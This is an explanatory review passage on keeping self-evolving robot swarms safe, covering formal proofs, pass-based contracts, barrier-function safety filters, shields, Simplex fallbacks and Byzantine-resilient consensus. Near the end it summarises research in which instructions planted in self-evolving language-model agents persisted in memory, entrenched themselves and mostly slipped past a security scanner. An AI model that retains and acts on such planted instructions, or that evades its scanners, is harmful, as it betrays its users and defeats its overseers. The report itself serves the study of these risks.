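In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) turned to networks with memory, whose decisions depend on what they observed earlier. They proved that one small network would balance a simulated pole on a cart indefinitely. One way to prove such a claim is to find an invariant, a set of situations that includes the starting point and the system can never leave. If the pole is balanced in every situation in the set, it stays balanced forever.

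The tests with several agents were smaller, with two or four agents and at most nine time steps, and the computing time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. If a warehouse robot made ten decisions a second, nine steps would cover less than a second of driving. The networks did not change during the checks, so a retrained network would need a new proof. According to *Semantic Foundations of Neuro-Symbolic Multi-Agent Systems* (Gutierrez, 2026), the formal foundations for groups of agents that combine neural networks with explicit reasoning are still limited.

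### Treating the swarm as a fluid

Another way to predict a large swarm is to stop following individual robots and describe how densely they fill each part of the floor. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, do this with an equation like those for substances that drift, spread and react. If ρ is the density of robots engaged in one activity, such as searching, then

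∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(uρ) + ∇·(D∇ρ) + R

The first term on the right describes robots moving towards a goal with velocity u. The second describes robots spreading out from crowded places at a rate set by D. R accounts for robots switching activities, for instance from searching to returning home.

Each robot's instructions also come from the equation. A neural network on the robot uses local sensor data to set how strongly to follow each goal, how much to spread out and how readily to change activity. Jin and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on small real robots, in foraging, formation driving and search and rescue. The network can set these values only within fixed bounds. This suggests the system could suit a self-evolving swarm, because engineers could study the whole permitted range before letting the robots relearn these few values.

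However, the equation matches the robots exactly only in the limit of a very large swarm, and the density it predicts is an average. Suppose it correctly predicts an average of three robots in the aisle by the fire door, where at most six are allowed. If the robots come and go independently, the aisle will still hold seven or more about 3% of the time, or 20 minutes in a ten-hour day. If they have learned the same detour, the aisle will probably be overcrowded for longer.

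### What survives an update

Some proofs can cover changes that engineers foresee. Konur and colleagues checked a range of probabilities of finding food. If an update makes the robots better at finding food, the result still applies as long as the new probability is within that range and nothing else in the model changes.

Proofs that require identical robots can also allow for several controller versions, if every version is known in advance. The version becomes part of the robot's state, so "searching with version 2" and "searching with version 3" are separate states. Every robot then follows the same large state diagram, even though different robots are in different parts of it. The 2019 paper on open systems likewise states that its results would extend to a finite number of kinds of agent.

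Neither approach covers a controller that nobody had thought of when the engineers did the proof. The robots Strobel and colleagues imagine would regularly produce such controllers, because they would write new code during a mission.

### Proving the whole from promises

An assume-guarantee contract states what a robot may assume about its surroundings and the other robots, and what it guarantees in return. Engineers prove the property of the group from these guarantees alone, so they don't need to know the controllers. The proof still holds after any update that keeps the guarantees, however much else the update changes. One simple contract is the rule that a robot at a crossing must wait once it has confirmed that it will.

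Take the warehouse limit of six robots in the aisle by the fire door. Suppose the engineers create six digital passes for the aisle, which the robots hand to each other by radio. Every robot guarantees two things:

1. It is in the aisle only while it holds a pass.
2. It never copies a pass, and it gives up a pass before another robot receives it.

In return, it may assume that only six passes exist at the start, that no robot is in the aisle without one, and that the radio never delivers the same pass to two robots.

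Handing over a pass does not create a new one, so there are never more than six passes. Every robot in the aisle holds a pass, and two robots cannot hold the same one, so there are never more than six robots in the aisle.

This argument does not depend on the size of the swarm, so it holds for 200 robots or 2,000 without any search for a cutoff. It also holds for any mixture of controllers that keep the two guarantees. If all 200 robots adopt a new controller in one night, the engineers have to make 200 checks, one for each robot, rather than test the 2^200 possible combinations of old and new versions.

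Under this contract, the robots that learned to avoid the main aisle at ten o'clock could all choose the same detour, but the seventh would have to wait outside. The robots might then queue and block something else, so the engineers would need another contract for where robots may wait.

The contract also doesn't ensure that any work gets done. A robot could keep its pass all day. If a radio message is lost during a handover, the pass is lost with it, and from then on only five robots can use the aisle at once. The supervisor could issue a replacement, but if the old pass turned up again there would be seven passes. The six passes guarantee a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens, but not a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually does.

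Contracts need more care when their guarantees depend on each other. Suppose each robot in a line is guaranteed to keep its distance, provided the robot ahead never brakes harder than an agreed limit. If the robots drive in a circle, every guarantee depends on another, and the reasoning could be circular. The reasoning is still valid if each robot's behaviour at any moment depends only on what the others have done up to then. No robot can then be the first to violate its guarantee, so all the guarantees hold.

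### When nobody can show that the promise holds

The weak point is the first guarantee. If it is false, the conclusion can be false even when the proof contains no mistakes. Suppose a robot uses a neural network to classify camera images as inside or outside the aisle, and retrains the network after every shift. One morning, reflections from a wet floor make the network classify the robot as outside when it is still 40 centimetres inside. The robot hands on its pass, another robot enters, and there are seven robots in the aisle.

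The engineers would struggle to prove this guarantee for the retrained network, because they would have to describe every image the camera might produce. They could test it instead, but 3,000 exits without a mistake would support only a claim of fewer than 1 early handover in 1,000 exits. If the robots make 2,000 exits a day and every robot only just meets this standard, there could still be two early handovers a day. With this evidence, the engineers can no longer claim, as they could with the proof, that there will never be seven robots in the aisle.

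Issuing only four passes would leave a margin, because the limit of six would hold even if two robots were in the aisle without a pass. The margin would help much less if many robots had learned from the same images and misjudged the same wet patch.

It may be better to base the guarantee on a part of the robot that does not learn. For example, the robot could give up its pass only after a simple sensor detects a marker beyond the end of the aisle. The engineers would then have to show that the sensor and marker work, and that no update can bypass them. They could also enforce the promise while the robot is running by blocking it from entering the aisle without a pass.

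## Limits enforced while the robots are running

Engineers can block unsafe actions even when nobody can prove that a learned controller will always meet a safety condition. A safety filter sits between the controller and the motors, checks each action the controller outputs, and alters or blocks any that would violate the condition. The controller can then change every night without anyone having to understand the change.

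*The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory that depends on this idea. People elsewhere send in programs, which the laboratory runs on a swarm of real robots. More than 30 times a second, a filter checks the robots' commands, and if any could lead to a collision, it substitutes the closest safe ones. In one experiment, ten robots swapped places under this filter. Much like a supervisor whose robots write new controllers overnight, the laboratory's staff run programs they didn't write, but the bodies of the laboratory's robots and the filter stay the same.

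### How fast two robots may approach each other

Many filters use a control barrier function, a number that is positive while the robots are safe and falls to zero at the limit of safety. These filters limit how quickly the number can fall.

Take two warehouse robots whose controllers set their velocities directly. Their centres are a distance d apart and must never come closer than D. A suitable barrier function is

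h = d² − D²

and the filter requires that

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α sets how quickly the robots may use up their margin. When they are far apart, h is large and may fall quickly. Close to the limit, it may hardly fall at all. Even if the robots use the whole allowance at every moment, h shrinks only as e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. Robots that start more than D apart therefore stay more than D apart.

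If c is the closing speed, the rate at which d shrinks, then dh/dt = −2dc. Putting this into the condition gives a speed limit:

c ≤ α(d² − D²) / 2d

For D = 1 metre and α = 1 per second, the limit at 2 metres is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75 metres per second. Neither robot controls the other's speed, so each approaches the other at no more than half the limit. Their combined approach speed then stays within the limit, and neither needs to know what the other will do next.

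| Distance between centres | Permitted closing speed | Each robot's half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.33 m/s | 0.67 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.75 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.42 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.18 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | 0 |

### When one robot stops doing its share

Suppose an update disables robot B's filter, and B drives towards robot A at 0.5 metres per second. When they are 1.2 metres apart, A is still allowed to approach at 0.09 metres per second, which would bring their closing speed to more than three times the limit. At 1 metre, A has to stop, but its half of the rule does not yet make it retreat. At 0.8 metres, A has to back away, but only at 0.11 metres per second, so B catches up.

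To stay safe, A would have to measure B's speed and do all the avoiding itself. At 1.2 metres it would need to reverse at 0.32 metres per second, which works only if nothing is behind it. Robots that treat every neighbour as uncooperative in this way become overcautious, as Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) point out in *GCBF+*.

Weak brakes cause a different problem. The rule above assumes that robots can change speed instantly, which real robots cannot. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, therefore base their barrier function on braking. If the two robots can brake at a₁ and a₂, the closing speed must satisfy

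c ≤ √(2(a₁ + a₂)(d − D))

If both can brake at 1 metre per second squared and are 2 metres apart, the limit on their closing speed is 2 metres per second. Each can drive at 1 metre per second, stop within half a metre and end up exactly 1 metre from the other. If B carries a load that halves its braking and neither filter accounts for it, B needs 1 metre to stop, and the robots end up half a metre apart. They collide if they are more than half a metre wide, even though both filters worked as designed.

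### Filters for whole teams

In a team, each robot has to satisfy such a condition for every neighbour at once. The filter that Wang and colleagues designed takes the acceleration û that the controller asks for and finds the closest permitted acceleration u:

minimise |u − û|², subject to the barrier condition for each neighbour and the robot's own acceleration limit

A computer can solve this kind of problem quickly. In a swarm of 100 robots, one robot's calculation took about 8 milliseconds, while a central computer took 238 milliseconds to handle all the robots together. Robots far enough apart can ignore each other, so each robot's work does not keep growing with the swarm.

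The researchers tested the filter on 20 simulated robots and eight real ones that had to swap places by crossing a crowded centre. They had designed the robots' ordinary controllers to cause collisions, but all the robots got through safely. Without central coordination, the simulated robots took longer, because each filter had to intervene earlier. Another paper, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt's *Safe Certificate-Based Maneuvers for Teams of Quadrotors Using Differential Flatness* (2017), applied the approach to five real drones.

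These robots ran fixed controllers, but the proof does not depend on which commands the controller issues. It should therefore carry over to a learning swarm better than most results, provided that updates do not change the filter, the sensors or the brakes.

### Barrier functions that robots learn

Writing a barrier function by hand is difficult for robots with complicated physics, such as drones. In *GCBF+*, Zhang and colleagues train a neural network to supply one. The network treats the robots as points in a graph, with a link between any two within sensing range. It calculates each robot's barrier value from that robot's links, so it can handle any number of neighbours. Zhang and colleagues proved that a single valid function of this kind protects a swarm of any size, but could not prove that the trained network is valid.

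Two later methods relax some of the assumptions. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) presents DGPPO, which learns without a model of the robots' physics. *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for teams of robots with different bodies. The safety rate in the table is the share of robots that complete a simulated run without a collision or, for Kim and colleagues, without coming too close to anything.

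| Method | Robots in training | Robots in simulated tests | Safety rate | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBF+ (2024) | 8 | Up to 1,024 | Over 80% with more than 1,000 robots | Up to 8 drones |
| DGPPO (2025) | 3 to 7 | 3 to 7 | Close to 100% | None in the original study |
| Kim and colleagues (2026) | 8 | Up to 128 | 98.9% with 128 robots of familiar types | 5 ground robots |

GCBF+ did better with more room. In larger arenas with 128 obstacles, more than 98% of the 1,024 robots stayed safe and reached their goals. On real hardware, six drones swapped places 32 times without a collision. By the same calculation as for update tests, 32 trials without a collision show only that the failure rate is probably below about 9%. DGPPO was later tested on hardware as well. *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used it to train drones in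 simulation and then transferred the result to real ones.

Even 98.9% is far from what a warehouse would need. It means one or two of the 128 robots came too close to something in a run of at most 90 seconds. If traffic were equally dense throughout a ten-hour shift, there would be more than 500 such cases.

Unlike the Robotarium's filter, the barrier function in GCBF+ and in the work of Kim and colleagues corrects the controller only during training. Nothing checks the controller's actions afterwards, and the safe behaviour is stored in the same network that drives the robot. If a self-evolving robot retrained this network, it could lose that behaviour, and no separate filter would catch the mistake.

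The work on mixed teams is still useful for robots whose bodies change, because each robot's network receives a description of how far the robot can change its velocity in each direction over the next moment. Kim and colleagues tested robots that could only drive forwards, a type absent from training, and found an average safety rate of about 98%. When they left car-like robots out of training and added them afterwards, the average was only about 86%. A new description can therefore sometimes replace retraining, but someone still has to test each new kind of body.

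### Shields for robots that learn by trial and error

A shield does a similar job for robots that choose from a list of actions, such as "go" and "wait". Researchers developed shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from rewards. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) notes that a shield can block unsafe actions both during learning and after deployment. Engineers build one from a specification:

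1. They write down the rule in temporal logic, for example that two robots are never in the crossing at once.
2. They divide the possible situations into a finite number of states and list which states can follow each combination of actions.
3. They mark every state that breaks the rule. Then they mark every state from which the robots cannot be sure of avoiding a marked one, and repeat this until there is nothing left to mark.
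4. In each remaining state, the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to another unmarked state.

The third step is to find danger before anything has gone wrong. If a robot needs two metres to stop and is at full speed one metre from an occupied crossing, it cannot stop in time, so the shield has to make it brake sooner.

A single shield for a whole swarm would have to cover every combination of robot positions. Ten robots with 100 possible positions each have 100^10, or 10^20, combinations. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues instead give each region of the floor its own shield. A robot joins a region's shield when it enters the region and leaves the shield when it exits. If entering would be unsafe, the robot stays where it is. The learning algorithm also receives a penalty for the unsafe choice, which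 discourages the robot from repeating it. The researchers prove that the resulting joint actions are safe.

A regional shield still needs information about the next action of every robot in its region. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) showed how to split a central shield into one shield per robot, so that the robots do not need to communicate. Without communication, however, the individual shields can block some joint actions that would have been safe.

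For example, suppose robots A and B arrive at a crossing together. A central shield permits three of the four combinations: only A goes, only B goes, or both wait. If the robots cannot communicate, each needs a separate shield with a list of actions that are safe whatever the other robot picks from its own list. "Go" cannot be on both lists, so the designers must choose one robot, say A, that may go and make B wait. If A also waits, B still cannot go, even though the crossing is empty. With four robots, a central shield permits five combinations, while separate shields permit only two.

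The priority can depend on anything both robots observe reliably, such as the time, so B need not always lose. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses the harder case in which each robot sees only part of the situation.

### A trusted controller in reserve

The Simplex design transfers control of the whole robot, whereas a filter corrects individual actions. When danger is near, a monitor switches from an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified to a simple backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

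For a warehouse robot, the backup could just brake. The monitor has to switch to the backup while the robot still has room to stop. A robot that drives at 1 metre per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs half a metre to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel 10 centimetres between checks, so the monitor must switch as soon as an obstacle is within 60 centimetres.

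The original design assumed one machine or a central controller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) gives every robot its own copy of the three parts and proves that the whole team is safe if each copy preserves safety locally. Its case studies include flocking and ground rovers.

Engineers usually have to prove in advance that a backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks at run time. In one of its case studies, neural networks flew groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. This suggests the architecture could suit robots whose backup controllers also change, as long as the checks remain correct.

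A monitor can also be useful without ever taking over, for example by counting how often a robot's safety filter intervenes. If the filter intervenes 20 times a day before an update and 200 times a day afterwards, the new controller is attempting unsafe actions far more often, even if there have been no collisions. This may be because it learned while the filter was preventing the consequences. If the count rises in 50 robots on the same day, they have probably learned the same behaviour. Engineers could use these counts to trigger a rollback before a case arises that the filter cannot handle.

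### How run-time limits fail

A filter can rely on wrong measurements of the robot it protects, as with the weak brakes above. The same problem arises when a robot swaps its lifting fork for a gripper 30 centimetres longer, because it can then hit a neighbour while their centres are still a metre apart. Every hardware change therefore requires a check of the filter's measurements, even if the controller stays the same.

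Delay also uses up the margin, because a real filter holds each command until its next calculation. If α is 1 per second, two robots 1.2 metres apart may approach each other at 0.18 metres per second. With five updates a second, they move less than 4 centimetres closer before the next update. If α is 10, they may approach at 1.8 metres per second, which would leave them only 83 centimetres apart at the next update, well below the 1-metre minimum. Zhang and colleagues found a similar drop in safety in *GCBF+* when they raised α to 100, while an α of 0.01 left more robots short of their goals.

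Tests on real robots show the effect of these approximations. In *VertexCBF* (2026), a delivery robot avoided pedestrians in all ten trials, although its barrier value briefly became negative. The filter could violate its own constraint in exchange for a penalty, and it held each command constant between updates. In one of three flights reported in *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026), a drone with a 22-centimetre radius came within 25 centimetres of an obstacle. The barrier value dropped below zero, but the drone did not touch anything because the researchers had built in a 35-centimetre margin.

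Safety filters can also prevent collisions but leave robots permanently stuck. In a deadlock, two robots meet head-on, each filter rejects any forward movement, and both stand still. Wang and colleagues resolve most deadlocks with a traffic rule that nudges every robot to the same side, so that the robots circle around each other. The rule cannot help a robot that has no room to move, and robots may still move without making progress. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) left obstacles out of its scaling tests because robots using GCBF+ were also known to deadlock around them.

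Sometimes no action satisfies all the conditions. A robot with others closing in from three sides, for example, may be unable to move away from one without approaching another too fast. Wang and colleagues handle this by making each robot keep enough distance that it can always brake to a standstill, and by switching to full braking when the filter finds no solution. This makes the filter more cautious. In a test with two simulated robots, it intervened for 5.4 seconds, compared with 4.5 for the ordinary version. The method also requires that stopping be safe, as it is for most warehouse robots but not for an aeroplane.

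The hardest failures to fix are those that a distance rule does not cover. Thirty robots can block a fire door while each stays a metre from the next, and if the filter caused a deadlock in front of the door, it would itself cause the blockage. An agent can also follow an instruction to pour water on an alarm clock and switch it on without breaking a distance rule. Some of these hazards can have their own run-time rule, such as the passes that limit the number of robots in an aisle. But somebody has to think of the hazard first, and a self-evolving robot may take on tasks that nobody considered when writing the rules.

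### Whether the filter itself may learn

If robots keep changing, a filter that stays the same will sooner or later contain a false description of them. This is the main argument for letting it update its model. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt's *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) describes a filter that does so in a limited way. Each robot starts by assuming that its neighbours have the weakest brakes in the swarm. It measures how hard they accelerate or brake and adjusts its estimate according to

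rate of change of estimate = k × (the larger of estimate and measurement − estimate)

The researchers proved that the robots stay safe as long as no robot overestimates how hard its neighbours can brake. They demonstrated the filter, though not specifically this learning rule, on three agile robots and one sluggish one. The agile robots did most of the avoiding.

The expression in brackets is never negative, so the estimate can rise but never fall. That is sensible for robots whose brakes stay the same, because a robot that has braked hard once can do it again. But if the brakes wear out, the neighbours keep relying on the old figure and the proof no longer applies. A filter for self-evolving robots would also have to account for declining braking ability, for example by lowering its estimates over time until a new measurement confirms them.

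The argument for freezing the filter is that the rest of the robot is allowed to change only because the filter does not. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the traditional Simplex design, in which engineers certify the switching logic and the backup controller beforehand. If the filter then learns, that certificate goes out of date, as any test result does when the thing tested changes.

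Learning could also make the filter too permissive. A robot that loses 40 minutes a week to unnecessary stops has thousands of records in which a smaller margin would apparently have been enough, but almost no records of collisions, because the filter prevented them. A learning process that rewards deliveries would therefore tend to reduce the margin.

The two positions are compatible if engineers decide separately what each part of the filter may learn. The safety condition and the code that enforces it could stay fixed, while measurements of brakes and body size change under supervision. How quickly a robot uses up its safety margin can probably vary more freely. Wang and colleagues proved that robots with different settings for this rate remain safe together. In the simple rule above, if one robot uses an α of 1 and the other an α of 2, the pair behaves as if both used 1.5. Engineers would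 still need to cap α according to how often the filter updates.

Letting robots make their filters stricter at any time without approval, and requiring approval only to loosen them, can cause problems. A stricter filter causes more deadlocks, and the change itself can leave a robot stuck. Suppose a robot is standing in a queue, 1.2 metres from the robots in front and behind, when it raises its minimum distance from 1 metre to 1.3. Both are now too close, and it cannot move away from one without approaching the other. A robot may therefore have to wait until it has room around it before making its filter stricter.

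## Containing faulty and dishonest robots

A safety filter limits how a robot moves, but not what it tells its neighbours. A robot can drive faultlessly and still report that a wet floor is dry. A Byzantine robot is a swarm member that sends wrong or inconsistent information because of a fault or an attack. Spare robots give little protection because, as *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* (2023) points out, a Byzantine robot changes what the others do, much like a robot that keeps signalling after its motors fail.

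### One stubborn robot among five

Robots often agree on a number by repeated averaging. Each robot sends its value to its neighbours, replaces it with the average of its own value and theirs, and repeats the process.

Suppose five warehouse robots need a common speed for an aisle that may be wet. All of them can hear each other, and in each round every working robot adopts the average of the five speeds sent. In metres per second, robot A proposes 0.4, B 0.5, C 0.6 and D 0.7. Robot E has a broken sensor and sends 1.8 in every round. The first average is 4.0/5 = 0.8, which is faster than any working robot proposed. In the second round, the four working robots send 0.8 and E sends 1.8, so the average rises to 1.0. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap. After ten rounds the working robots are at 1.67, and their speed keeps approaching 1.8.

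LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a small change to this procedure, known as W-MSR. The engineers first choose F, the largest number of bad neighbours that any robot should be able to cope with. In each round, every robot then does the following:

1. It sorts the values it has received.
2. It discards the F highest values that are above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
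3. It does the same with the F lowest values below its own.
4. It averages what is left, including its own value.

With F = 1, the first round goes like this:

| Robot | Own value | Discards | Averages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 and 1.8 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 and 1.8 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.4 and 1.8 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6 |

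In later rounds A also approaches 0.6, and E has no influence. The robots did not need to identify E as the broken one. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that the working robots stay within the range of their own starting values, here 0.4 to 0.7, as long as none of them has more than F bad neighbours. A false value inside that range can still shift the result a little. If E had sent 0.7 in every round, the others would have settled at about 0.61.

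### The links that agreement requires

Robots can stay in a safe range without ever agreeing. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight robots in two groups of four. Each robot has links to every other robot in its own group and to two robots in the other. Suppose one group starts at 0.4, the other at 0.6, and F is 2. Every robot discards the two values from the other group as extreme, so no robot ever changes its value, even though all eight work perfectly.

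Whether the working robots can agree using W-MSR depends on the network's robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbours outside its own group. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) states that the working robots will agree if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no robot has more than F bad neighbours.

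The number 2F + 1 comes from counting neighbours. If a robot in the group with the highest values has 2F + 1 neighbours outside the group, at most F of them are bad, so at least F + 1 send honest values, all lower than the robot's own. The robot can discard only F lower values, so at least one honest value from outside gets through and pulls it towards the rest. Less robustness does not guarantee this. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) notes that for every F some 2F-robust network fails, and describes the stronger condition as the trade-off for a rule that takes little computation.

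Five robots that all hear each other just meet the condition for F = 1, but four would not. With five, the smaller of any two separate groups has at most two members, each with at least three neighbours outside the group.

In larger swarms, this requires many extra radio links, because each robot needs at least 2F + 1 neighbours to tolerate F bad ones. A warehouse with 200 robots needs only 199 links to connect them all, but at least 300 to tolerate one bad neighbour per robot and at least 2,100 to tolerate ten. Meeting these minimums does not guarantee that the rule works. In the eight-robot example, every robot has the required five neighbours, and the rule still fails.

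Warehouse robots also move, so their links keep changing. Checking whether a given network is robust enough is coNP-complete, according to *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022), so no known method is fast for every large network. Engineers can avoid the check by using layouts with proven robustness, and *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) shows how to build such layouts with the fewest links. Yuan and Ishii found in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) that W-MSR needs fewer connections when robots relay each other's messages.

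*Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) raises the further difficulty that someone has to estimate the number of bad robots beforehand. This is hard in a self-evolving swarm, because one bad lesson could turn a robot's neighbours bad all at once. The proofs also concern robots that follow a fixed rule and exchange a single number. A learned controller may contain thousands of numbers, and there is no obvious way to say which of two controllers is higher.

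### Making false reports expensive

In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) made robots pay to send reports. The robots maintained a blockchain, a shared record that every robot stores and no single robot can rewrite. A program on the blockchain, called a smart contract, collected the reports and handled the payments. The swarm had to estimate the share of floor tiles that were white, which was actually 25%.

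A robot pays 40 tokens to submit a report. Once the contract has as many reports as there are robots, it rejects any that differ from the swarm's current estimate by more than 20 percentage points. The average of the accepted reports becomes the new estimate. Robots with accepted reports get their 40 tokens back and share the tokens that the rejected robots lose. If the contract rejects three of 16 reports, the other 13 robots share 120 tokens, or about 9.2 each. Every robot also receives a basic income of 20 tokens, but at increasingly long intervals. All of them can therefore take part at first, but a robot whose reports keep being rejected soon runs out of tokens.

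Strobel and colleagues tested the system on up to 24 real robots and 120 simulated ones. When nine of 24 robots always reported that there were no white tiles, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. When a quarter of the robots were Byzantine, it stayed below 2.1 points, compared with more than 6.5 for a plain average of all the readings. In the larger simulated swarms, it was below 3 points. The false reports slowed the swarm because the contract needed more time to collect enough good ones.

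The computing demands were modest. On a small onboard computer with 512 megabytes of memory, the blockchain used about 26% of the processor's capacity and at most 16% of the memory. Ten hours with 120 simulated robots produced 74 megabytes of data. The robots could exchange data only within 10 centimetres of each other, and eight robots in an arena of 3.6 square metres were out of contact most of the time. They still reached agreement, though more slowly than larger groups in the same space. But the blockchain added entries at least 15 seconds apart, which is far too slow for deciding which robot goes first at a crossing.

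The protection fails if more than half of the robots are Byzantine. Strobel and colleagues also acknowledge that false reports close to the current estimate would pass, with a small chance that such reports could gradually shift the estimate.

The system sometimes penalised honest robots too. In one simulated run, two of the 18 working robots sent poor estimates early on, when they had seen only a few tiles. The contract rejected these estimates, and both robots earned far fewer tokens than the other working robots. The floor never changed during a run, but for changing environments Strobel and colleagues suggest a contract that drops old estimates or detects changes. Without such a contract, the first robot to notice a change would lose its tokens for reporting it.

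### When the outlier is right

Robot A's proposal of 0.4 metres per second in the speed example may have been right. Suppose A is the only robot that has driven through the wet patch. Robots B, C and D discard its value in the first round, just as they discard E's, and A itself then speeds up to 0.6. The rule that protects the group from a broken sensor can therefore also discard the only proposal that accounts for the water.

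Whenever a robot in a self-evolving swarm is the first to learn something useful, it behaves differently from all the others. A fault detector that compares each robot with a fixed description of normal behaviour would soon flag most of the swarm.

*To err is robotic, to tolerate immunological* (Tarapore, Lima and colleagues, 2015) borrows an idea from the immune system, which tolerates the body's own tissues even when they change during puberty. Each robot watches its neighbours and describes each one by six yes-or-no features, such as whether it has moved recently and whether it turns when others are close. The robot runs a model of two kinds of immune cell, one that triggers a reaction and one that suppresses it. Patterns of features that several neighbours share build up suppressing cells, so the robot accepts them as normal without anyone having to define normal behaviour in advance.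 A rare pattern triggers a reaction unless it closely resembles a common one.

In *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017) adapted the method to robots with noisy, short-range sensors and had the robots vote on whether each suspect was faulty. They simulated a swarm of 20 robots, one of them faulty, and tested seven kinds of fault. The swarm either performed a simple behaviour, such as flocking, or foraged, with robots switching between several roles.

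| Case | Share of the time that the swarm flagged the robot |
|---|---|
| Simple behaviours, five of the seven faults | 89% |
| Simple behaviours, disconnected proximity sensors | 55% |
| Simple behaviours, faulty distance-and-direction sensor | 32% |
| Foraging, six of the seven faults | 84% |
| Foraging, faulty distance-and-direction sensor | 1% |
| Healthy robots | 1% to 3% |

The worst result is less alarming than it looks because the foraging robots made little use of the faulty sensor, so the fault hardly changed their behaviour. In a self-evolving swarm, though, such a fault could stay hidden until an update made the robots rely on that sensor.

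The researchers also made the whole swarm change its behaviour, for example from flocking to homing in on a landmark and back. The robots switched either all at once or one at a time, 12.5 or 25 seconds apart. False alarms averaged no more than 1% in every case. This is the closest test so far to a swarm that learns, but the researchers had programmed the behaviours, and a second robot always switched within 25 seconds of the first. By contrast, a warehouse robot that discovers a better way to take corners might be the only one doing it for weeks.

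In the 2015 study, one robot out of 20 switched from gathering with the others to moving away from them, which is an ordinary swarm behaviour when all the robots do it. On average, its neighbours classed it as abnormal 70% of the time. Such an alarm shows only that a robot is different, so it would be more useful as a reason to test the robot's new behaviour, as engineers would test any other update, than as a reason to exclude the robot.

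### When most of the swarm drifts

In another of the 2015 experiments, all 20 robots stopped moving, and the detector classified this as normal, as its designers intended. It flags a stopped robot as faulty only when the others keep moving. A warehouse operator, however, would consider 200 motionless robots an emergency.

W-MSR has the same weakness. Suppose the safe speed is 0.5 metres per second, but four of the five robots have learned to drive at 0.8. With F = 1, those four discard the careful robot's value. The careful robot can discard only one of theirs, so its own speed rises to 0.725 after one round and then approaches 0.8. The proof still holds, because the robots stay within the range of values that the rule treats as honest, but the last safe robot now drives too fast. In a token economy, a careful robot far enough from the majority would lose its tokens.

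Slow drift does not even produce an outlier, because robots that all speed up by 1% a week always match each other.

Detecting drift across a whole swarm requires a reference that does not drift with it. Fixed limits on speed and crowding are one option. Engineers could also keep a few robots on the original controller, bar them from learning, and compare the rest with them every week. These reference robots would have to ignore their neighbours' values, because averaging those values into their own would make them drift too. They would also miss out on improvements, and a difference between the two groups would not show which was better.

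### How shared learning carries a defect

Unlike a wrong report, which does damage while robots are using it, a wrong lesson can outlast the robot that produced it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng et al., 2026) surveys this problem for software agents built on language models. In an ordinary agent, a harmful instruction usually loses its effect when the session ends. A self-evolving agent may save the instruction to memory, build it into a tool or train on it, and then pass it on through shared memory.

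The survey describes how such a defect can reinforce itself. A bad memory entry distorts the agent's judgement of which experiences are worth learning from, so the agent stores more bad entries. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which planted instructions became more entrenched over successive rounds of self-modification, and others in which small disturbances grew into serious misbehaviour. An agent can also keep a flawed tool because it is useful.

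Lin and colleagues also tested 40 attacks on two open-source agent systems. They report that all 40 persisted in Hermes, which was designed around self-evolution, and that its built-in security scanner blocked only one on the route through which the agent changes itself. The two figures are not fully consistent, but by either one the scanner missed nearly all the attacks. The survey divides attacks on self-evolving agents into 25 categories and finds no effective defence for 17 of them.

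These were software agents, so applying the results to robots is an inference. A defect could spread by similar routes among robots that share memories or controllers, even without an attack. The harmless household lessons that made agents less safe in Zhao and colleagues' study could spread the same way.

### Quarantine, provenance and limits on sharing

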